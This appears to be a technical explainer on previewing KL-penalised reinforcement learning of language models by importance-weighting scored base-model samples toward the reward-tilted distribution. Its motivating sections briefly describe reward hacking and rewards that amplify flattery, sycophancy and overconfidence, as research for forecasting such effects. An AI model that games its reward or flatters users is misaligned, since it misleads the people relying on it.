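# Estimating a reward-tilted output distribution from a finite set of sampled candidates

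## The distribution that reward training aims at

Reward tilting multiplies the probability of each outcome by the exponential of its score, then rescales the probabilities so that they sum to one. A common form of reinforcement learning for language models has a tilted distribution as its ideal end result. The formula for this distribution uses only the model before training and the reward, so one can try to preview the trained model without training it, by sampling a finite set of outputs from the starting model, scoring them and giving higher-scoring outputs more weight.

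### A model, a reward and a penalty

For a fixed prompt, a language model defines a probability distribution over possible responses, and generating a response means sampling from that distribution. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) set the problem up this way in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, and treat a reward as a function that assigns a single number to each text. The number may come from a reward model, which is a second network trained on human judgements of which of two answers is better, or from a program that checks whether a mathematical answer is right. Training against a reward model of this kind is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) points out that the mathematics is the same for both kinds of reward.

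In reinforcement learning, the model generates responses, a reward function scores them, and each training step shifts probability toward the ones that scored well. Researchers call the model being trained the policy, and the model before this training the base model or reference policy.

If training maximised only average reward, the optimal policy would put all its probability on the highest-scoring text, or texts if several tied, which would make it a poor language model. Korbak and colleagues stress that even a reward that captured human preferences perfectly would have the same degenerate optimum.

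The usual remedy is to subtract a penalty for moving away from the base model. According to *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023), the penalty keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate, and it preserves variety in the outputs.

Write p(y) for the base model's probability of an output y, q(y) for the policy's probability of it, and r(y) for its reward. The penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one distribution lies from another:

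KL(q ‖ p) = Σ q(y) log[ q(y) / p(y) ]

In words: take the outputs that the policy produces, ask how many times likelier the policy makes each one than the base model did, and average the logarithm of that ratio. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. The divergence is zero when the two distributions agree on every output, and positive otherwise. The objective of KL-penalised training is then

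J(q) = Σ q(y) r(y) − β KL(q ‖ p)

The first term is the policy's average reward. The KL coefficient β is the amount of average reward a policy must gain to offset each nat of KL divergence.

### Deriving the optimum

Finding the best q takes a few lines of algebra and no calculus. The derivation below follows Dymetman (2026), *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*.

Start by moving the reward inside the logarithm. Since r(y) equals β log exp(r(y)/β), the two terms of the objective merge into one sum:

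J(q) = −β Σ q(y) log[ q(y) / ( p(y) exp(r(y)/β) ) ]

The product p(y) exp(r(y)/β) looks like a reweighted base model, but its values do not generally sum to one. Call their sum Z, and divide by it to get a proper distribution, pₜ:

Z = Σ p(y) exp(r(y)/β)

pₜ(y) = p(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Now put Z pₜ(y) in place of the product. Because the values of q sum to one, log Z comes out of the sum on its own:

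J(q) = β log Z − β KL(q ‖ pₜ)

The first term does not depend on q. The second is never positive and is zero only when q equals pₜ. So pₜ is the one best policy, and its score is β log Z.

The only outside fact this argument uses is that a KL divergence cannot be negative, which follows from the inequality log x ≤ x − 1. When x is pₜ(y)/q(y) and both sides are averaged over outputs y drawn from q, the left side becomes −KL(q ‖ pₜ) and the right side is at most 1 − 1 = 0.

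Here pₜ is the tilted distribution and Z is its normaliser, often called the partition function. The last form of the objective also applies to a policy with limited capacity. Among the distributions a network can represent, the one with the highest J has the smallest divergence from pₜ, so pₜ remains the target even if the network cannot represent it.

The formula is much older than language models. Dymetman (2026) traces it through several fields in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*. Physicists call it a Gibbs or Boltzmann distribution, reinforcement learning researchers call it a softmax policy, and control theorists had derived it by the mid-2000s. Korbak and colleagues read it as Bayes' rule, with the base model as the prior belief and exp(r(y)/β) as the evidence.

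### Tilt strength, and a trap in the notation

The tilt strength t = 1/β, which multiplies the reward in the exponent, is often easier to think about than β. A small β means a weak penalty and a strong tilt.

Papers use conflicting symbols for the tilt strength and the KL coefficient, which can reverse the apparent meaning of a result. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2025) writes the KL coefficient as 1/β and the tilt as exp(β × reward), so its β is t here. Dymetman's note on exponential families uses λ for the tilt strength, whereas *New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) uses λ for the KL coefficient, which is the inverse of the tilt strength. A value of λ = 0.1 is therefore a tilt strength of 0.1 in Dymetman's note and 10 in *New Desiderata*. If raising the symbol's value moves the policy further from the base model, the symbol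 is a tilt strength.

The value of t also means little without the scale of the reward. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) notes that multiplying every reward by c has the same effect as dividing β by c. Adding a constant to every reward for a prompt does not change the distribution, because the extra factor appears in both the numerator and Z and cancels.

### Three outputs at two tilt strengths

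Suppose a prompt has three possible outputs, A, B and C, with rewards 0, 1 and 2. The base model produces them with probabilities 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01, so the output with the highest reward is the least likely.

| Output | Base probability | Reward | Factor at t = 1 | Tilted, t = 1 | Factor at t = 3 | Tilted, t = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0 | 1 | 0.739 | 1 | 0.133 |
| B | 0.09 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.201 | 20.1 | 0.268 |
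| C | 0.01 | 2 | 7.39 | 0.061 | 403 | 0.598 |

At t = 1, multiplying each base probability by its factor gives 0.900, 0.245 and 0.074. These sum to Z = 1.219, and dividing each by Z gives the tilted column. At t = 3, Z is 6.742. A is still the usual output at t = 1, but C, which has a base probability of 0.01, becomes the most common output at t = 3.

The tilted distribution scores higher on the objective than any other policy. At t = 3, where β is one third, the base model has no penalty and scores its average reward, 0.11. A policy that always answers C has a reward of 2, but its KL divergence from the base model is log 100 = 4.61 nats, so it scores 0.46. The tilted distribution has an average reward of 1.46 and a divergence of 2.49 nats, so it scores 0.64. At t = 1, the always-C policy would score −2.61, far below the base model's 0.11.

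Comparing two outputs is simpler than computing either probability, because Z drops out of the ratio:

pₜ(y) / pₜ(y′) = [ p(y) / p(y′) ] × exp( t × [ r(y) − r(y′) ] )

Tilting multiplies the odds of one output against another by a factor that depends only on t and the difference in reward. C starts at odds of 1 to 90 against A. At t = 1 the factor is e² and the odds become about 1 to 12. At t = 3 the factor is e⁶ and the odds become about 4.5 to 1 in favor of C.

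If two outputs have equal rewards, the factor is one and their odds are the same as under the base model. Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville (2026) emphasise in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* that the ideal policy does not favour one correct answer over another any more than the base model did. In an example from Dymetman's paper on binary rewards, a prompt has three correct outputs, with base probabilities 0.10, 0.22 and 0.18, and two wrong ones. As β approaches zero, the probabilities of the wrong outputs also approach zero, and those of the correct outputs approach 0.20, 0.44 and 0.36, the same proportions as before.

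Output B's probability climbs from 0.09 to a peak of about 0.32 near t = 2.25, then falls. A slightly stronger tilt raises an output's probability only while its reward exceeds the current average, and that average keeps rising with t. A behaviour that looks favoured at one tilt strength may therefore lose probability as the tilt gets stronger.

Tilting also cannot give positive probability to an output whose base probability is zero, because the product is zero whatever the reward. *The Invisible Leash* (2025) assumes this limit in its analysis by considering only policies that give zero probability wherever the base model does. Language models usually assign every text some positive probability, so strict zeros are rare, and what matters in practice is how small the probability is. If the example had a fourth output with reward 3 and a base probability of one in a trillion, that output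 would not become as likely as C until t reached about 23.

Some published training settings imply tilts of that size or larger. In *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained with β = 0.005, which makes t = 200, and measured reward in standard deviations. For every standard deviation of extra reward, the ideal policy multiplies the odds of a response by e²⁰⁰, a number with 87 digits. Taken literally, the optimum would put almost all its probability on the very top-scoring texts.

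### Why anyone wants a preview

The practical motive is to save compute. Teams that find a flaw in a reward model edit it, for instance by adding a penalty or retraining it on cleaner data, but learn whether the edit worked only after a training run. Wang and colleagues say such a run takes hundreds of GPU-hours, so teams test most edits on short runs or not at all. *PoEM* (Hamidieh, Daras and Torralba, 2026) also objects to having to restart training whenever the reward changes, and aims to "predict and preview" the result without training.

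A preview can show which behaviours a reward would amplify, including ones the reward doesn't measure. Suppose that in the example A is a one-line answer, B and C are each a page long, and the reward scores only correctness. The share of long answers still rises from 10% in the base model to 26% at t = 1 and 87% at t = 3, because length is correlated with correctness in this model's outputs.

As t increases, the average of any feature of the outputs changes at a rate equal to its covariance with the reward, which measures how strongly the two vary together. A feature can have a large covariance with the reward even if the reward doesn't include it. For example, Wang and colleagues changed how much a reward model rewarded headers, lists, closing summaries and lists of resources. Response length also changed, although none of the edits assigned a value to length. Their forecasts, made from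 16 sampled responses per prompt, included this change.

Such side effects can be harmful. Lamparth and colleagues trained a three-billion-parameter Llama model with a penalty on long responses. The responses became shorter, but the model also expressed more confidence and answered fewer open-ended trivia questions correctly. The penalty caused both of these side effects, since the same training without it left confidence and accuracy at their starting levels. Measuring only length would have made the edit to the reward look successful. They recommend checking such an edit on outputs selected using the new reward or produced by a model trained on it, and reporting the drift in confidence and sycophancy along with the usual scores.

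Another motive is predicting reward hacking, in which a model earns high reward without doing the task. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) try to predict the first training step at which at least half of a model's outputs are hacks. In their coding experiments, the starting rate of hacking did not determine this step on its own. Some models that hacked more at the start took longer to reach the halfway mark, and the order of the training prompts and the learning rate also affected the timing. The tilted distribution does not include training steps, so it can suggest that a hack will become common but not when.

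### Why sampling is necessary

The obstacle to computing pₜ directly is Z, which sums over every possible text. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens (the word fragments a model builds text from), there are 10⁵⁰⁰ responses of exactly 100 tokens, and each would need a probability and a reward. Rafailov and colleagues say that even estimating Z takes a lot of computation, and *Preference Optimization via Contrastive Divergence* (2025) describes the exact calculation as often infeasible.

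A preview depends on Z because it estimates shares, such as the fraction of all responses that are long or overconfident. Comparing two particular responses doesn't require Z, since it cancels from their odds. Generating from pₜ one token at a time is also difficult. The correct probability of the next token depends on the rewards of all possible continuations, so each partial response requires a separate sum over an enormous number of them.

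However, Z is the mean of exp(t × reward) over outputs drawn from the base model. *Accelerating RL for LLM Reasoning with Optimal Advantage Regression* (Brantley, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses this fact to estimate β log Z from as few as eight responses per prompt. The same samples, weighted by exp(t × reward), can also approximate the tilted distribution.

Training may stop short of the optimum, as Wang and colleagues found when the response to a reward edit levelled off below what 1/β implies. It may also use no KL penalty, which is the default in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026). A preview can therefore differ from the trained policy because the samples approximate the tilted distribution poorly, because training produces a different distribution, or both.

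## Computing the estimate from scored samples

Self-normalised importance sampling estimates averages under one distribution using samples from another. Here the samples come from the base model, and the averages are under the tilted distribution. The procedure below is for one prompt, one tilt strength t and one behaviour of interest, such as flattery.

1. Draw n outputs independently from the base model. These are the candidate pool.
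2. Score each output with the reward, which gives r₁, …, rₙ.
3. Label each output: fᵢ = 1 if it shows the behaviour, 0 if it does not.
4. Compute a weight wᵢ = exp(t × rᵢ) for each output and divide it by the sum of all n weights. Call the result vᵢ.
5. Add up the vᵢ of the outputs that show the behaviour. The total, Σ vᵢ fᵢ, is the estimated share of the behaviour under the tilted distribution.

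Step 4 is a softmax of the rewards. The yes-or-no label fᵢ can come from a person, a classifier or a text search, and it does not affect the weights. fᵢ can also be a quantity such as response length, in which case step 5 gives the average length under the tilt.

Computing the weights directly can cause overflow. At t = 200, a reward of 4 requires computing e⁸⁰⁰, which is too large for double-precision arithmetic. Subtracting the pool's highest reward from every reward first avoids this. The subtraction multiplies all the weights by the same constant, which step 4 divides out.

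### Why the rewards are enough

In importance sampling generally, the weight of a sample is its probability under the target distribution divided by its probability under the distribution that produced it. For a tilted target and base-model samples this is

pₜ(y) / p(y) = exp(t × r(y)) / Z

The base probability cancels because it is a factor of the tilted probability, so the procedure works even with a model that returns text without token probabilities. The unknown Z cancels in step 4 because it is the same for every output to the prompt. Owen (2018), in *Monte Carlo*, justifies this step with the law of large numbers. As n grows, the average of wᵢfᵢ approaches Z times the true share and the average of wᵢ approaches Z, so their ratio approaches the true share.

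The cancellation requires outputs sampled from the base model itself. Sampling at a lower temperature or cutting off unlikely tokens produces outputs from a different distribution, and the weights above would then tilt that distribution instead. To correct for this, each weight must be multiplied by the output's base probability divided by its probability under the sampler used, as in the training method of *BRAIN* (Pandey, Nandwani and colleagues, 2024). Small mismatches can occur even with the right settings. Zhang (2026) points out in *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* that generation and training software can assign different probabilities with identical parameters, because of quantisation and differences in numerical code.

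Sampling the outputs doesn't depend on t or the reward, so the same pool can be reused for any tilt and any reward. A new tilt requires computing n exponentials, a new reward function requires rescoring the same texts, and a new behaviour requires relabelling them. Owen calls this kind of reuse a what-if simulation and warns that it becomes unreliable for distributions far from the one sampled, where the effective sample size (roughly, the number of equally weighted outputs the pool is equivalent to) is low. Reuse also helps when comparing two versions of a reward, because both forecasts share sampling error, part of which usually cancels in the difference.

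### A pool of ten

Suppose the base model gives ten outputs to a prompt. Six have reward 0, three have reward 1 and one has reward 2. The reward-2 output and one of the reward-1 outputs contain flattery, which the reward does not measure.

| Outputs | Reward | Flattery | Weight of each, t = 1 | Share of total, t = 1 | Weight of each, t = 3 | Share of total, t = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0 | no | 1 | 27.8% | 1 | 1.3% |
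| 2 | 1 | no | 2.72 | 25.2% | 20.1 | 8.6% |
| 1 | 1 | yes | 2.72 | 12.6% | 20.1 | 4.3% |
| 1 | 2 | yes | 7.39 | 34.3% | 403.4 | 85.9% |

At t = 0 every weight is 1, so the flattery share is the unweighted proportion, 20%. At t = 1 the ten weights sum to 21.54, and the two flattering outputs account for 10.11 of that, or about 47%. At t = 3 they account for 423.5 out of 469.7, or about 90%.

Most of that 90% comes from one text, the output with reward 2. If that output had not contained flattery, the estimate at t = 3 would have been 4%.

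### Expected reward, the normaliser and the KL divergence

The same weights give the expected reward, Σ vᵢ rᵢ. In this pool it is 0.50 before tilting, 1.06 at t = 1 and 1.85 at t = 3.

The average of the unnormalised weights estimates Z. It is 2.15 at t = 1 and 46.97 at t = 3. Its logarithm, called the log-mean-exp, is 0.77 at t = 1 and 3.85 at t = 3.

The estimate of Z is unbiased because it is a sample mean and Z is the corresponding mean under the base model. The estimate of log Z is biased low because the logarithm flattens as Z increases, so overestimating Z raises the logarithm less than underestimating Z by the same amount lowers it. For example, if Z were 2 and pools gave estimates of 1 or 3 equally often, the average logarithm would be 0.55, whereas log 2 is 0.69. For large pools, the bias is about the variance of the estimate of Z divided by 2Z² in magnitude, which shrinks in proportion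 to 1/n.

It is a worse mistake to average the logarithms of the weights instead of taking the logarithm of their average. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) warn that this error does not shrink with more samples. Their training method, *DISA*, estimates log Z for each prompt in advance. With base-model samples, the average log weight is t times the average reward, which in the pool at t = 3 is 1.5 instead of 3.85. By an identity in Zhang's paper, this gap of 2.35 nats equals KL(p ‖ pₜ), the divergence of the base model from the tilted distribution.

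The divergence in the other direction, which is the one the training objective penalises, also comes almost free. Since log[pₜ(y)/p(y)] equals t × r(y) − log Z, averaging over the tilted distribution gives

KL(pₜ ‖ p) = t × (expected reward under the tilt) − log Z

For the pool this is 0.30 nats at t = 1 and 1.69 nats at t = 3.

### The standard error of a weighted share

For a large pool, the standard error of the weighted share s = Σ vᵢ fᵢ is approximately

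SE = √[ Σ vᵢ² (fᵢ − s)² ]

This is the sample version of a variance formula that Owen gives for ratio estimates. With equal weights, it reduces to the usual √[s(1 − s)/n].

The pool of ten gives 20% ± 13 percentage points before tilting, 47% ± 22 at t = 1, and 90% ± 10 at t = 3. The ± 10 is misleadingly small because the error formula comes from a Taylor expansion that needs the average weight to be close to Z, and ten samples are far too few for that at t = 3. If the base model produced these kinds of output in the proportions 6 : 2 : 1 : 1, about 35% of fresh pools of ten would contain no reward-2 output, and estimates of the flattery share from those pools would average about 29% at t = 3.

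A guaranteed bound avoids the Taylor expansion but is looser. *BR-SNIS* (Cardoso, Samsonov and colleagues, 2022) quotes one for any feature with values between −1 and 1. For a yes-or-no label, it implies a mean squared error of at most M/n, where M is the second-moment ratio, the base-model average of the squared weight divided by the square of the average weight. If the proportions above were exact, M would be 1.78 at t = 1. With 1,000 outputs, the root-mean-square error would then be at most 4.2 points, compared with 2.2 from the approximate formula.

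A preview usually covers many prompts, and its main result is the average of their shares. If the prompts are a random sample, the standard error of this average is the standard deviation of the shares divided by the square root of the number of prompts. The standard error accounts for noise within each pool and real differences between prompts, but not for finite-pool bias, which averaging over more prompts does not remove.

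### Normalising within each prompt

Each prompt has its own tilted distribution and its own Z, because training changes how the model responds to a prompt but not which prompts arrive. Pooling the outputs from all prompts and dividing by one sum would estimate a different distribution, in which the reward also changes how often each prompt appears.

We can add a second prompt to the pool of ten. None of its outputs flatter, and its rewards follow the same pattern but are 3 higher: six 3s, three 4s and one 5. At t = 1, normalising each prompt separately gives flattery shares of 47% and 0%, which average 23%. Normalising them jointly gives 2%, because the second prompt's weights are e³ (about 20) times the first's. At t = 3, the correct average is 45%, but joint normalisation gives 0.01%.

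The extra 3 points should have made no difference, and might mean only that the reward model gives higher scores to the topic of the second prompt. Hamidieh and colleagues remove such offsets by subtracting each prompt's average reward before any fitting.

Even after centring the rewards like this, each prompt's weights must be normalised separately, because otherwise prompts with widely spread rewards dominate the estimate. Suppose all ten outputs to the second prompt have the same reward and none flatters. After centring, their average weight is 1 at any tilt, while the average for the first prompt is 10.5 at t = 3. Normalising the two prompts together would give 82% flattery, but the correct average is still 45%.

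Joint normalisation has legitimate uses elsewhere. *V-MPO* (2019), a reinforcement learning algorithm for control tasks, normalises its weights over all states and actions together, where a state corresponds to a prompt. *Relative Entropy Regularized Policy Iteration* (Abdolmaleki, Springenberg and colleagues, 2018) normalises within each state, which is the method a preview should use.

### Choosing the tilt from the training settings

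If the trainer uses the KL-penalised objective with the reward as given, t = 1/β. The rewards in the preview have to be on the trainer's scale, after any division by a standard deviation.

Many current methods rescale the reward during training, which can make 1/β badly wrong. Group Relative Policy Optimisation (GRPO), a widely used example, samples a group of responses to each prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation, σ. *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (Vojnovic and Yun, 2025) shows that for large groups, dividing by σ acts like replacing β with βσ. With rewards of 0 and 1 and β = 0.04, a prompt the model gets right half the time has σ = 0.5 and an effective coefficient of 0.02. At a 1% success rate, the coefficient is 0.004. The effective coefficient also changes during training, because σ falls as the policy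 settles on one kind of answer.

The shape of the optimum changes too, so using 1/(βσ) as the tilt doesn't solve the problem. GRPO's usual penalty is an estimator whose gradient matches that of the reverse KL divergence, KL(p ‖ q). Vojnovic and Yun derive the stationary policy for this training, ignoring GRPO's clipping of large updates. That policy multiplies each base probability by 1/(1 − x) instead of the exponential factor, where x is the output's reward minus the policy's average reward, all divided by βσ. This is close to eˣ only when x is small.

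When there are only two possible answers, one right and one wrong, some exponential tilt always reproduces the resting policy, so we can solve for that tilt. Vojnovic and Yun's large-group formula raises a 10% success rate to 99.87% at β = 0.04, the default in a popular training library when they wrote. A tilt of t = 8.8 has the same effect, whereas the naive value 1/β is 25, and 1/(βσ) with the base model's σ is 83. The matching tilt also varies by prompt, from 7.8 at a base success rate of 50% to 11.1 at 1%.

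Some implementations subtract the KL penalty from the reward before GRPO normalises it. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) objects to this because, with right-or-wrong rewards, it multiplies the penalty's gradient by 1/√[s(1 − s)], where s is the current success rate on the prompt. The factor is 2 at a 50% success rate and about 10 at 1%. The arrangement is still convenient for a preview, because the division rescales reward and penalty together and leaves their balance within a prompt unchanged. Training on that prompt stops changing the policy q when r(y) − β log[q(y)/p(y)] is the same for every output y, which makes q the exponential tilt at t = 1/β. The factor does still affect how strongly each prompt influences the network's shared parameters.

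Methods that target the tilted distribution directly can have the same problem with units. In DISA, Wang and colleagues set the tilt to 15 but apply it to group-normalised rewards, and they note that the effective tilt then depends on the prompt. When four of eight responses are correct, the standard deviation is 0.5, so the tilt is 30 in units of the original reward, compared with about 45 when only one is correct.

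### Choosing the tilt by matching

When the training settings don't determine t, or there is no KL penalty, one can decide how far the policy is likely to move from the base model and find the t that moves the weighted pool equally far. Both the KL divergence and the expected reward increase with t unless all the rewards are equal, so bisection finds this t in a few steps.

For the pool of ten, a target of 1 nat gives t = 1.92, with an expected reward of 1.56 and a flattery share of 73%. Matching an expected reward of 1.5 instead gives t = 1.79 and a flattery share of 70%. If both quantities are known for a finished training run and they imply very different values of t, then either the pool does not represent the model's outputs well or the run did not end near any tilted distribution.

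Abdolmaleki and colleagues do this matching inside a training algorithm for simulated robots. At each step they reweight sampled actions so as to raise their estimated value, while keeping the average KL divergence from the previous policy below a limit ε. The solution is a softmax, and its temperature (β in the notation used here) is the value that minimises

β ε + β × (average over prompts of log Z)

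where each prompt's log Z is the log-mean-exp at t = 1/β. The slope of this expression in β is ε minus the average KL divergence, so at the minimum the two are equal. The function is convex, and in practice a few steps of gradient descent per batch were enough. One β serves every prompt, so prompts with widely spread rewards move further than ε and others move less.

A KL target also removes the dependence on reward scale. If every reward doubles, the t that meets the target halves and the weights stay the same. *SPO* (2024), which also reweights samples this way, reports that a limit on the KL divergence was far easier to set than a penalty coefficient, and that one value worked in every environment tried.

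The best source for the target is probably an earlier run with the same base model and recipe. Hamidieh and colleagues faced a similar problem when they predicted a new policy by combining policies already trained on other rewards. Two of their training recipes discarded the reward's scale, so the trained policies moved about equally far from the base model whatever the reward. The combined policy moved too little at its default strength because the changes from the separate policies partly cancelled. They scaled it up until its log-probabilities had shifted about as much as those of the existing policies. In each setting, the median combined reward then recovered between 83% and 100% of the gain from real training.

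The match can fail for two reasons. Training logs often record KL divergence per token, while the formulas here use KL divergence over whole responses. Also, a pool of n outputs cannot represent a divergence above log n (2.30 nats for ten outputs) or an expected reward above that of its best output, so no value of t can reach a target beyond those limits.

If training had no KL penalty, using even a well-matched t means assuming that the policy reached its reward with roughly the minimum KL divergence from the initial model. It is safer to report the behaviour's share as a curve over a range of tilts, which requires no samples beyond the existing pool.

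### The same weights inside training methods

Some training algorithms compute these quantities at every step. BRAIn, the method of Pandey and colleagues, draws several outputs per prompt, computes their normalised weights and trains the policy to raise the log-probability of each output in proportion to its weight. Because every weight is positive, this alone would raise the probability of bad outputs as well as good ones. BRAIn therefore subtracts a second set of normalised weights, which measure how likely each output already is under the current policy. At the start of training the policy is still the base model, so BRAIn subtracts 0.1 from each weight in the pool of ten. At t = 1 the net weights are −0.05 for each reward-0 output, +0.03 for each reward-1 output and +0.24 for the reward-2 output. The subtraction improved results considerably in their experiments on summarisation and dialogue.

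The optimal-advantage regression of Brantley and colleagues uses the log Z estimate instead. It trains the policy so that β log[q(y)/p(y)] matches r(y) − β log Z, which the tilted distribution satisfies exactly. They use β = 1/2 to compute the estimate from eight responses, but β = 0.001 for training. They chose the larger value to make the estimate smoother. With right-or-wrong rewards, the estimate of β log Z at β = 1/2 is 0.29 if one of the eight responses is correct and 0.72 if four are. At β = 0.001, the corresponding estimates are 0.998 and 0.999, so a prompt that the model rarely solves looks almost the same as one that it solves half the time.

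## Why a finite pool understates the shift

Estimates from separate pools for the same prompt vary, and the standard error measures that variation. But even the average over many pools would differ from the true tilted rate. For a behaviour that the reward favours, this average is too low, sometimes by most of the gap between the base rate and the tilted rate.

### The average estimate is the rate under soft best-of-n

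Soft best-of-n generates a single answer by drawing n outputs from the base model, giving them the same weights vᵢ as the preview does, and returning output i with probability vᵢ. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (Verdun, Oesterling and colleagues, 2025) proposed it as a way to approximate the tilted distribution without training.

For any one pool, the chance that the returned output shows a behaviour is the total weight of the pool members that show it, Σ vᵢ fᵢ, which is also the preview's estimate. The estimate's mean over all possible pools therefore equals the rate of the behaviour under soft best-of-n. So at every pool size and tilt, the preview's bias is the difference between the behaviour's rate under soft best-of-n and its rate under the tilted distribution.

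Verdun and colleagues derive the probability that soft best-of-n returns a particular output y. With w(y) = exp(t × r(y)), and W₂, …, Wₙ for the weights of the other n − 1 pool members, it is

Pₙ(y) = p(y) × E[ n w(y) / ( w(y) + W₂ + … + Wₙ ) ]

The tilted distribution has w(y)/Z in place of the expectation. In a pool of n candidates, an output's own weight is also part of the denominator, so no output can become more than n times as likely as under the base model. In the three-output example, output C has a base probability of 0.01 and a tilted probability of about 0.60 at t = 3, but its average estimate from pools of ten cannot exceed 0.10.

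### A behaviour that starts at 10%

Suppose 10% of the base model's outputs show a rewarded behaviour, and the tilt gives each of them 20 times the weight of an output without it. With rewards of 1 and 0, this is a tilt of t = log 20, or about 3. The behaviour's true rate under the tilt is 0.1 × 20 / (0.1 × 20 + 0.9), or about 69%.

The average estimate is 18% with pools of two, 49% with pools of ten and 67.5% with pools of 100. For pools of ten, the possible results are:

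| Rewarded outputs in the pool | Chance of such a pool | Estimated share |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 34.9% | 0% |
| 1 | 38.7% | 69.0% |
| 2 | 19.4% | 83.3% |
| 3 | 5.7% | 89.6% |
| 4 or more | 1.3% | 93% or higher |

About two thirds of the pools give an estimate that is correct or too high, but the average is too low because the underestimates are larger than the overestimates. One more rewarded output than expected raises the estimate by 14 points, while one fewer lowers it by 69.

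Adding prompts does not reduce the bias, which depends on the number of outputs per prompt because each prompt's weights have to be normalised separately. With 1,000 prompts that all behave like this one and ten outputs each, the average estimate would be about 49%, with a standard error of 1.2 points, so the true rate of 69% would lie 17 standard errors away.

### The limits: the base model and best-of-n

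With n = 1, the single output gets all the weight whatever its reward, so the average estimate equals the base rate at any tilt. As t grows with n fixed, the weight concentrates on the highest-reward output in the pool, and soft best-of-n approaches best-of-n. In the two-outcome example, the average estimate from pools of ten cannot exceed 65%, the chance that a pool contains the behaviour, even as the true tilted rate approaches 100%.

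Best-of-n moves only a limited distance from the base model. Let u be the reward quantile of an output, meaning the fraction of base-model outputs that score no higher. If no two outputs tie, *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) shows that best-of-n multiplies the base probability of an output by n uⁿ⁻¹. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this factor over the outputs that best-of-n returns. For those outputs, u is the largest of n uniform random numbers, and its logarithm averages −1/n. The divergence is therefore

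log n − (n − 1)/n

or 1.40 nats for n = 10 and 3.62 for n = 100. Ties can only reduce it. In the two-outcome example, where nearly every output ties with others, best-of-10 is just 0.89 nats from the base model. Aminian and colleagues credit the general upper bound to Ahmad Beirami and colleagues, who assumed a finite set of outputs with distinct rewards, and to Youssef Mroueh, who relaxed the assumption of distinct rewards.

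This limit matters at the tilts implied by some training settings. At t = 200, with rewards measured in standard deviations, a lead of 0.05 over another output multiplies an output's relative weight by about 22,000. A preview from 16 outputs would then nearly always put all the weight on the one with the highest reward. If the rewards follow a bell curve, the predicted gain would average 1.77 standard deviations, the expected maximum of 16 draws, however much larger the ideal policy's gain was.

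Best-of-n also generally differs from a weaker tilt. The two distributions coincide only if n uⁿ⁻¹ = exp(t × r)/Z, which requires the reward to be a constant plus (n − 1)/t times log u. With other rewards, a preview that has reached the best-of-n limit shows a policy that is not the optimum of KL-penalised training at any β.

### Behaviours that a small pool overstates

The direction of the bias depends on where a behaviour's outputs rank in reward. The tilted distribution multiplies an output's base probability by w/Z, while soft best-of-n multiplies it by a different factor. *Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation* (Phan, Mackey and Alvarez-Melis, 2026) proves that the soft best-of-n factor always lies between w/Z and some fixed number c. On average, outputs with w/Z above c are therefore too rare, and those with w/Z below c are too common.

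It follows that the average predicted reward is never above the true tilted reward. A behaviour found mostly in middling outputs can still look more common than it should. In the three-output example at t = 3, pools of ten give these averages:

| Output | Reward | Base model | Average estimate, n = 10 | Tilted distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 90% | 49% | 13% |
| B | 1 | 9% | 42% | 27% |
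| C | 2 | 1% | 9% | 60% |

Most pools of ten contain no C. In those pools, B is the best output available, so it receives much of the weight that should have gone to C.

For large pools there is a simple approximation. If s(t) is the true share of the behaviour at tilt t, and M is the second-moment ratio, a Taylor expansion of the weighted estimate gives

bias ≈ −(M/n) × [ s(2t) − s(t) ]

The doubled tilt appears because squaring a weight exp(t × r) gives exp(2t × r). A large pool therefore understates a behaviour if doubling the tilt would make it more common, and overstates it if doubling would make it rarer. In the two-outcome example, M is 4.86 and s(2t) is 97.8%, so the formula gives a shortfall of 1.4 points for n = 100, and the true shortfall is 1.5. For n = 10, the formula gives 14 points, but the true shortfall is 20.

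### How fast the bias shrinks

Cardoso and colleagues quote a general guarantee that the size of the bias is at most 12M/n for a feature with values between −1 and 1, provided M is finite. Shifting a yes-or-no label by one half improves this bound to 6M/n. The constant is pessimistic, since for n = 100 in the two-outcome example it allows a bias of 29 points. The result is mainly useful for showing that the bias falls at least as fast as 1/n once the pool is large.

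Verdun and colleagues give a tighter bound on the expected reward, for rewards between 0 and 1 and a finite set of possible outputs. They write λ for 1/t and define

M(λ) = exp(1/λ) / Z − 1

M(λ) is the weight of an output with reward 1 divided by the average weight, minus one, and is different from the second-moment ratio M. The expected reward under soft best-of-n falls short of the expected reward under the tilted distribution by at most a fraction M(λ)/(M(λ) + n) of the latter.

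In the two-outcome example, M(λ) is 5.9 and the expected reward equals the behaviour's rate. For n = 10, the bound on the shortfall is 37% of the true rate, and the actual shortfall is 29%. For n = 100, the bound is 5.6% and the actual shortfall is 2.2%.

The proof also covers behaviours that the reward does not measure. For each output, the average estimate is at least n/(n + M(λ)) times the output's tilted probability. Summing over all outputs that show a given behaviour gives the same guarantee for that behaviour. However, if some outputs reach the maximum reward of 1, M(λ) approaches 1/p − 1 as the tilt grows, where p is the total base probability of those outputs. If p is one in a million, the bound is of little use at strong tilts until the pool approaches a million candidates.

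Verdun and colleagues also bound the divergence KL(pₜ ‖ Pₙ) by log(1 + (M − 1)/n), where M is the second-moment ratio. For n = 10 in the example, the bound is 0.33 nats and the actual divergence is 0.08 nats.

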